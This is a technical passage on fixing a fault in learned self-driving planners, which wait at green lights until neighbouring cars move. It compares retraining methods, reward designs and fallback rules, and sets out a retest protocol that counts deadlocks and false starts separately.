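| The plan jumps from waiting to driving when the car's own motion is changed from rest to rolling, with the neighbours still | Inertia problem |
| The car stays beside still neighbours but starts when they move or are absent, and changing its own motion doesn't free it | Neighbour-watching |
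| None of these changes makes a consistent difference | No cause established |

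## Retraining the planner and testing the repair

No published study has retrained a planner with the green-light deadlock and shown that it then starts while the cars beside it are stationary. Several remedies address part of the problem, and they differ in how directly they break the link between the neighbouring cars' movement and the ego vehicle's start. Some also make other errors more common.

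### Training on edited scenes

Recordings contain few frames in which the movement of nearby vehicles doesn't match the traffic light, so an obvious remedy is to create more by editing the recordings. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) does this for a planner trained on nuPlan. It describes nearly the same fault, in which a planner may slow down because nearby vehicles do, rather than because the light is red.

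For each training scene, their software makes two altered copies. The positive copy changes something that should not affect the human's path, so the recorded path is still correct. The negative copy changes something that should affect it, so the recorded path may now be wrong. The software picks each edit at random from this list:

| Edit | Copy |
|---|---|
| Slightly change the ego vehicle's position, speed, acceleration or steering | Positive |
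| Remove road users that do not interact with the ego vehicle | Positive |
| Remove everything ahead of the ego vehicle | Negative |
| Insert a lead vehicle in its path | Negative |
| Remove road users that interact with it | Negative |
| Reverse the traffic light, if the ego vehicle is approaching it with no lead vehicle | Negative |

The network turns the original scene and both copies into lists of numbers, and training adds the loss

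−log [exp(s⁺/σ) / (exp(s⁺/σ) + exp(s⁻/σ))]

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the original's similarities to the positive and negative copies, and σ is 0.1. Both similarities are at most 1. If the network represents a reversed light the same way as a harmless edit, s⁺ equals s⁻ and the loss is about 0.69. If s⁻ is 0.4 lower than s⁺, the loss falls to about 0.02. To reach a low loss, the network therefore has to represent the light's colour.

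Reversing the light creates both of the scenes that recordings lack. A car waiting at red beside other waiting cars is now at a green light beside stationary cars, and a car leaving on green with the traffic is now at a red light beside moving cars. But the planner never learns what to do in these scenes, because the recorded path no longer fits them and Cheng and colleagues therefore use the negative copies only in the loss above. So a network could represent the colour accurately and still start when the car alongside does.

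Removing road users that don't interact with the ego vehicle is more direct, because the planner also learns the recorded path on the positive copies. If the edit deletes the car alongside, the planner learns to start on green without it. But the planner may still wait when a car is standing in the next lane, because the edit removes the car rather than making it stationary.

The car behind is a harder case because the software treats a road user as interacting if its future positions overlap the ego vehicle's path. Taken literally, this rule includes the car behind, which soon drives over the same stretch of road. The positive edit would then never remove that car, which is the neighbour in Bergamini and colleagues' original example, and the negative edits would teach the network that its presence matters.

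The published ablation adds the planner's components one at a time but does not separate the six edits. Together, the edits raised the score from 90.69 to 91.66 on 280 scenarios with replayed neighbours, and training took 45 hours instead of 22. The score's progress component rose from 89.86 to 91.30. Fewer late starts could explain that rise, but so could many other improvements.

Scores in reactive traffic provide no evidence that the fault was fixed either. *CarPLAN* lists results for PLUTO and for PlanTF, an earlier planner by the same lead researcher, built without the contrastive training. On nuPlan's hard scenarios, PLUTO scores higher than PlanTF with replayed neighbours (74.0 against 69.7) but lower with IDM neighbours (59.7 against 61.6). The planners differ in other ways, and IDM traffic causes errors of its own, so this doesn't show that PLUTO has the fault. But if the edits had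 removed a strong dependence on the neighbours' timing, PLUTO's score should have dropped less than PlanTF's when that timing changed, and it dropped more.

#### Giving the edited scenes a correct path

A stronger version of this remedy would pair each edited scene with the right action. If the developer changes a light to red, the right path stays behind the stop line. If they change it to green, they can insert a normal start from another recording or generate one with a simple rule.

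In the toy planner, every such frame adds one to a, the number of frames in which the light matches the correct action. For a car first in line, the earlier example had a = 3 and b = 10, which gave the light a weight of 0.23. Another 87 correctly labelled frames would raise the weight to 90/100, or 0.9. That is almost nine seconds of edited driving for each recorded start. A program can easily generate this for planners that read object lists.

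In related work, *Good Data Is All Imitation Learning Needs* (2024) fine-tunes a planner in CARLA on scenes derived from counterfactual explanations, which are found by searching for a change to the input that would alter a decision. The fine-tuned planner commits fewer infractions. The ablation has a column for red lights but none for failing to start on green.

Wrong labels are a particular danger for these edits, and many of nuPlan's inferred light colours are wrong. Reversing a wrong colour produces the right one, so training would treat the true scene as the altered one. The edits are safer on scenes where someone has checked the colour.

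#### Learning from other drivers' starts

Training data contains few examples of a car starting from the front of a queue, partly because training normally uses only the path of the car that recorded the data. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, retrained PLUTO with the recorded paths of some surrounding vehicles as extra demonstrations, treating each one as the ego vehicle. With 100,000 scenarios, its score on nuPlan's hard set rose from 74.81 to 77.38, in a test where surrounding vehicles again followed their recorded paths.

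Their selection rule is a poor fit for this fault because it favours vehicles that turn. The probability of choosing a vehicle is proportional to exp(h/τ), where h is its total change of heading in radians. With τ = 0.5, a car that turns through 90 degrees is about 23 times as likely to be chosen as one that drives straight ahead. Cars that left first on green while a neighbour stayed behind would be better choices for repairing the deadlock. The developer would also need to know the colour of the light facing each chosen car, which the recording car's cameras often cannot capture.

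### Making the light easier to use

A planner can't respond to a traffic light that is missing from its inputs. Xiaomi EV measured the effect of adding the light's state while developing DriveRL, the planner that the camera-based DriveZero learns to imitate. DriveRL learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions in simulation and receiving rewards or penalties for the results. Attaching the light's state to each piece of road in the map raised all six of DriveRL's nuPlan scores, by 0.29 to 1.86 points.

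On nuPlan's standard validation scenarios with replayed neighbours, the planner scored 93.35 without traffic-light input, when it could infer the light's colour only from other parts of the scene. With the input, it scored 94.76. A developer who saw only the first score would hardly suspect that the input was missing.

The researchers then added a training objective for obeying red lights. In scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light, violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six scores also fell, by between 1.21 and 3.14 points. nuPlan's score leaves out red-light violations, so a planner that stops more often loses points for progress and gains none for obeying the light. But the scores would also fall if the planner had become hesitant at green lights. The researchers don't report how often it stayed stopped on green, so part of the drop in violations may have come from the planner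 stalling more often.

Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, did count both errors. They gave a camera-based planner an extra training task, reporting the light's colour and the stop line's position, and gave more weight to rare moments such as hard braking and starting from rest. With both changes, the share of cases in which the planned path overshot the stop line on red fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, but unnecessary stops on green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. With the extra task alone, unnecessary stops rose to 4.0%.

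The differences are small, and the test is open-loop and doesn't sort the scenes by what the neighbours were doing, so it can't show whether the extra stops were related to them. It does show that a planner can learn to recognise the light better and still stop more often when it should go.

The extra weight on starts, which Sai Sudhakar and colleagues introduced for planners that stop well but do not set off again, has no effect on the toy planner's choice between cues. In all 13 frames where the light and the car alongside differ, the ego vehicle is stopped or nearly stopped and is about to speed up, so these frames all get the same extra weight. Both a and b grow by the same factor, and w stays at 0.23. To favour the light, the developer would have to add weight only to the frames in which the human leaves before the neighbours do.

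### Adjusting for the light in the calculation

Other methods keep the recorded scenes and change what the network learns from them. CausalVAD (2026) is a camera-based planner that uses causal intervention in this way. The textbook version of the idea is called backdoor adjustment. With the toy planner's symbols, it is

p(A | do(N)) = Σ_L p(A | N, L) · p(L)

where do(N) again means setting the neighbour's movement by hand, and the sum runs over the colours of the light. The right side averages over the colours as they occur in general, not as they occur together with that movement. This removes the part of the correlation that exists only because both drivers respond to the same signal.

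The formula requires the light's colour, which some datasets lack. It also requires a good estimate of what a human does on green beside a stationary car, which is hard to get from recordings. In the earlier example, the human drives in only three of the 13 such frames, so the estimated probability of driving is 0.23, the same as the light's weight before adjustment. Most of these frames fall within the driver's reaction time, so even a correct calculation yields a planner that usually waits.

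Adding the time since the light turned green would separate a normal reaction from a long wait. The planner would then need recordings of drivers who left while a neighbouring car stood still for several seconds, and those are the rarest. Adjustment cannot create these recordings, so it would work best combined with edited scenes.

### Reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, the planner no longer has to match a recorded start. A car that waits forever never reaches its goal, so the reward can penalise a deadlock directly. Zhou and colleagues combined an imitation-trained planner with reinforcement learning and tested it among IDM vehicles, with these results:

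| Outcome | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 30.8% | 49.6% |
| Stuck | 44.7% | 1.3% |
| Collided | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Left the road | 8.9% | 26.8% |

The share of stuck runs fell by 43.4 percentage points, but the share that reached the goal rose by only 18.8. The other 24.6 points were runs that ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road. The benchmark's 9,096 scenes give the same recorded situations different goals, to expose planners that merely continue their past motion. The tests did not vary the lights or hold neighbouring vehicles still, so the fall in stuck runs is not evidence that the method fixes a green-light deadlock.

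The reward explains why the car rarely stands still. At each 0.1-second step, the planner receives the distance it has gained towards its goal, in metres, minus 0.1. In the run shown in the table, this term had a weight of ten, so the planner lost one point for each step it stood still, or 80 points in eight seconds. Reaching the goal added ten points. No term mentioned traffic lights, so waiting at a red light brought the same penalty as a deadlock on green. The reward therefore favours crossing on red if the junction looks empty.

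The penalty for waiting also didn't need to be so high. With a weight of one instead of ten, only 1.6% of runs got stuck. A reward meant to repair this fault should penalize waiting only when the light is green and the road is clear, and should penalize crossing on red more than a wait of any length.

DriveRL's main reward is gentler. It awards up to one point over a 22-second run for driving quality, such as comfort and a safe distance from other vehicles. A car that never moves could earn nearly all of that point, so the main incentive to start moving is the half-point bonus for reaching the goal. A collision subtracts one point. This reward has no term for red lights either, and Xiaomi EV reports violations separately.

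The traffic used in training matters as much as the reward. DriveRL trains with replayed neighbours in half of its simulated scenes and IDM neighbours in the other half. In both, the car alongside normally leaves soon after green, so a planner that waits for it loses very little reward. The planner can learn that waiting is a mistake only if some neighbours in training stay stopped after the light turns green.

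The simulator already makes some vehicles brake suddenly to expose the planner to an event that recordings rarely contain. At the start of a run, it marks 3% of the vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle as candidates, and each candidate then has a 5% chance of braking at every step. The same kind of override could keep the car alongside or the car behind stationary after the light turns green.

#### Self-play

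In self-play, the planner under training also drives some of its neighbours. The actions do not come from human recordings, so the recorded correlation between neighbours and starting disappears. Xiaomi EV trained four versions of DriveRL that drove up to ten neighbours as well as the ego vehicle. The best averaged 93.11 over the six nuPlan scores, compared with 93.01 for ordinary training, and the other three averaged between 92.24 and 92.40. The researchers suggest that more natural interaction does not raise scores in nuPlan's IDM traffic.

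Self-play alone does not teach traffic rules. The planner will learn to stop at a red light if crossing traffic makes it dangerous to go, but at an empty junction it has no incentive to wait unless the reward provides one. Self-play can also create a new correlation, because identical planners may learn to set off together.

Random action selection during self-play training may keep a deadlock from showing up. While DriveRL learns, it picks at random among likely actions, so one of the waiting cars will sooner or later edge forward and release the others. In tests, it always takes the most likely action, so the same cars could stand still. A planner trained by self-play therefore needs a deadlock test with the settings it will use on the road.

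#### When another planner copies the result

The camera-based DriveZero learns by copying DriveRL's paths on recorded frames, not in simulation. In those frames, the neighbours still leave when the light turns green, so this step can bring back the old correlation even if DriveRL ignores its neighbours.

A teacher that reacts faster than a human does would weaken the correlation. If the teacher starts 0.2 seconds after green and the car alongside starts after 1.3 seconds, as in the earlier example, the light matches the teacher in 11 of the 13 frames that matter, so the light's weight rises from 0.23 to 0.85.

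Xiaomi EV show scenes in which the human driver hesitated or stayed stopped with a clear road ahead, while DriveZero planned to drive on. Driving on is an improvement if the light was green but a false start if it was red, and the benchmark's score would not have penalised the false start.

### Why a forced creep is not a repair

Some systems include a rule that gets a stalled car moving. TransFuser, for example, makes the car creep forward after 55 seconds at rest. If the planner was waiting for neighbouring cars to move, the creep often produces the motion it needs to continue. The car behind closes the gap, the ego vehicle's own speed is no longer zero, and the planner drives on across the junction. A benchmark that counts only completed routes records a success, although the planner will wait another 55 seconds at the next light.

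The timer also runs regardless of the light's colour. Suppose red and green last 30 seconds each, and a car with the fault stops during red. If it stops within the first five seconds, the creep begins near the end of green. If it stops any later, the creep begins during the next red, so the rule may replace a deadlock with a false start.

Using rules to choose between plans can also hide the fault. PLUTO's full version simulates the network's 20 most confident plans and scores each one with rules for safety, comfort and progress. It then adds 0.3 times the network's confidence in each plan and picks the plan with the highest total. A plan that drives off on green scores higher on progress than one that stays, so the car may start even if the network is more confident in a plan that waits.

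Without this step, PLUTO scores 89.04 with replayed neighbours and 80.01 with IDM neighbours. With it, the scores are 93.21 and 92.06. Most of the full system's resistance to a change of traffic therefore comes from the rules rather than the retrained network. The rules are worth keeping on the road as a backup, but they can only choose among the plans the network generates, so if all 20 end at the stop line, the car stays there.

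### The retest

A test of the repair should begin with the network alone, with the creep rule, the plan selector and any other fallback switched off, because otherwise a fallback may be the reason it passes. The tester can then repeat the runs with everything switched on, because that is the system that will drive on the road.

*PlanRL* (2026), which trains planners by reinforcement learning in CARLA, shows why both sets of results are useful. Adding a rule-based component to its planner raised the infraction score from 81% to 87%, where higher means fewer or milder infractions, but lowered the share of the route the car completed from 99% to 93%. Readers could not have seen this trade-off from the complete system's results alone.

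The runs can follow the scripted scenario described earlier, at junctions that the developer didn't use for retraining. If the repair used edited scenes with thousands of motionless cars beside a green light, the planner may have learned that motionless cars mean "go". The tester should therefore also include the same cars at a red light, and change details that the training edits kept fixed, such as the type of vehicle alongside or the number of lanes. If the same software made the training and test edits, the planner may also have learned to recognise traces of the editing.

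The four combinations of light and neighbours cover a car that is first in line. Retraining can also make a planner too bold behind other cars, so the retest needs scenes with a lead vehicle:

| Ego vehicle's place | Light | Neighbours | Correct behaviour | Error to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Green | Still | Starts | Deadlock |
| First | Green | Car alongside leaves | Starts | Failure to start |
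| First | Red | Still | Stays | Running a red light |
| First | Red | Car alongside leaves on a green arrow | Stays | False start |
| Second | Green | Lead vehicle still | Waits | Collision or unsafe approach |
| Second | Green | Lead vehicle leaves | Follows at a safe distance | Failure to follow |
| Second | Red | Lead vehicle crosses on red | Stops at the line | False start |

The fifth row tests whether the repair has overcorrected. A planner that obeys only the light would accelerate into a lead vehicle that has stalled at a green light. A developer could easily produce such a planner by training on frozen neighbours without distinguishing their positions.

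Deadlocks and false starts need separate counts, because their total can fall while one of them rises. In *RedLight-VLA*, for instance, unnecessary stops on green rose slightly more than overshoots on red fell. *PlanRL* lists red-light infractions and blocked cars per kilometre in separate columns, which is a good model for reporting the two counts.

The old and new planners should drive the same scenes, so that the tester can see which results changed. Suppose the repair fixes 12 scenes and breaks 3. If the repair had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The tester should still examine the three broken scenes, especially if the new error is a false start.

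One good result may come from the random starting weights, so the developer should train several networks with the repair and several without it, and compare the two groups. If only some of the repaired networks pass, the repair has not reliably removed the cue, although a network that passed may still be good enough to use.

The last check is ordinary driving in reactive traffic, counting collisions and road departures as well as stalls. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the repair eliminated nearly all stuck runs, but the car left the road three times as often, which a tester counting only stuck runs would have missed.
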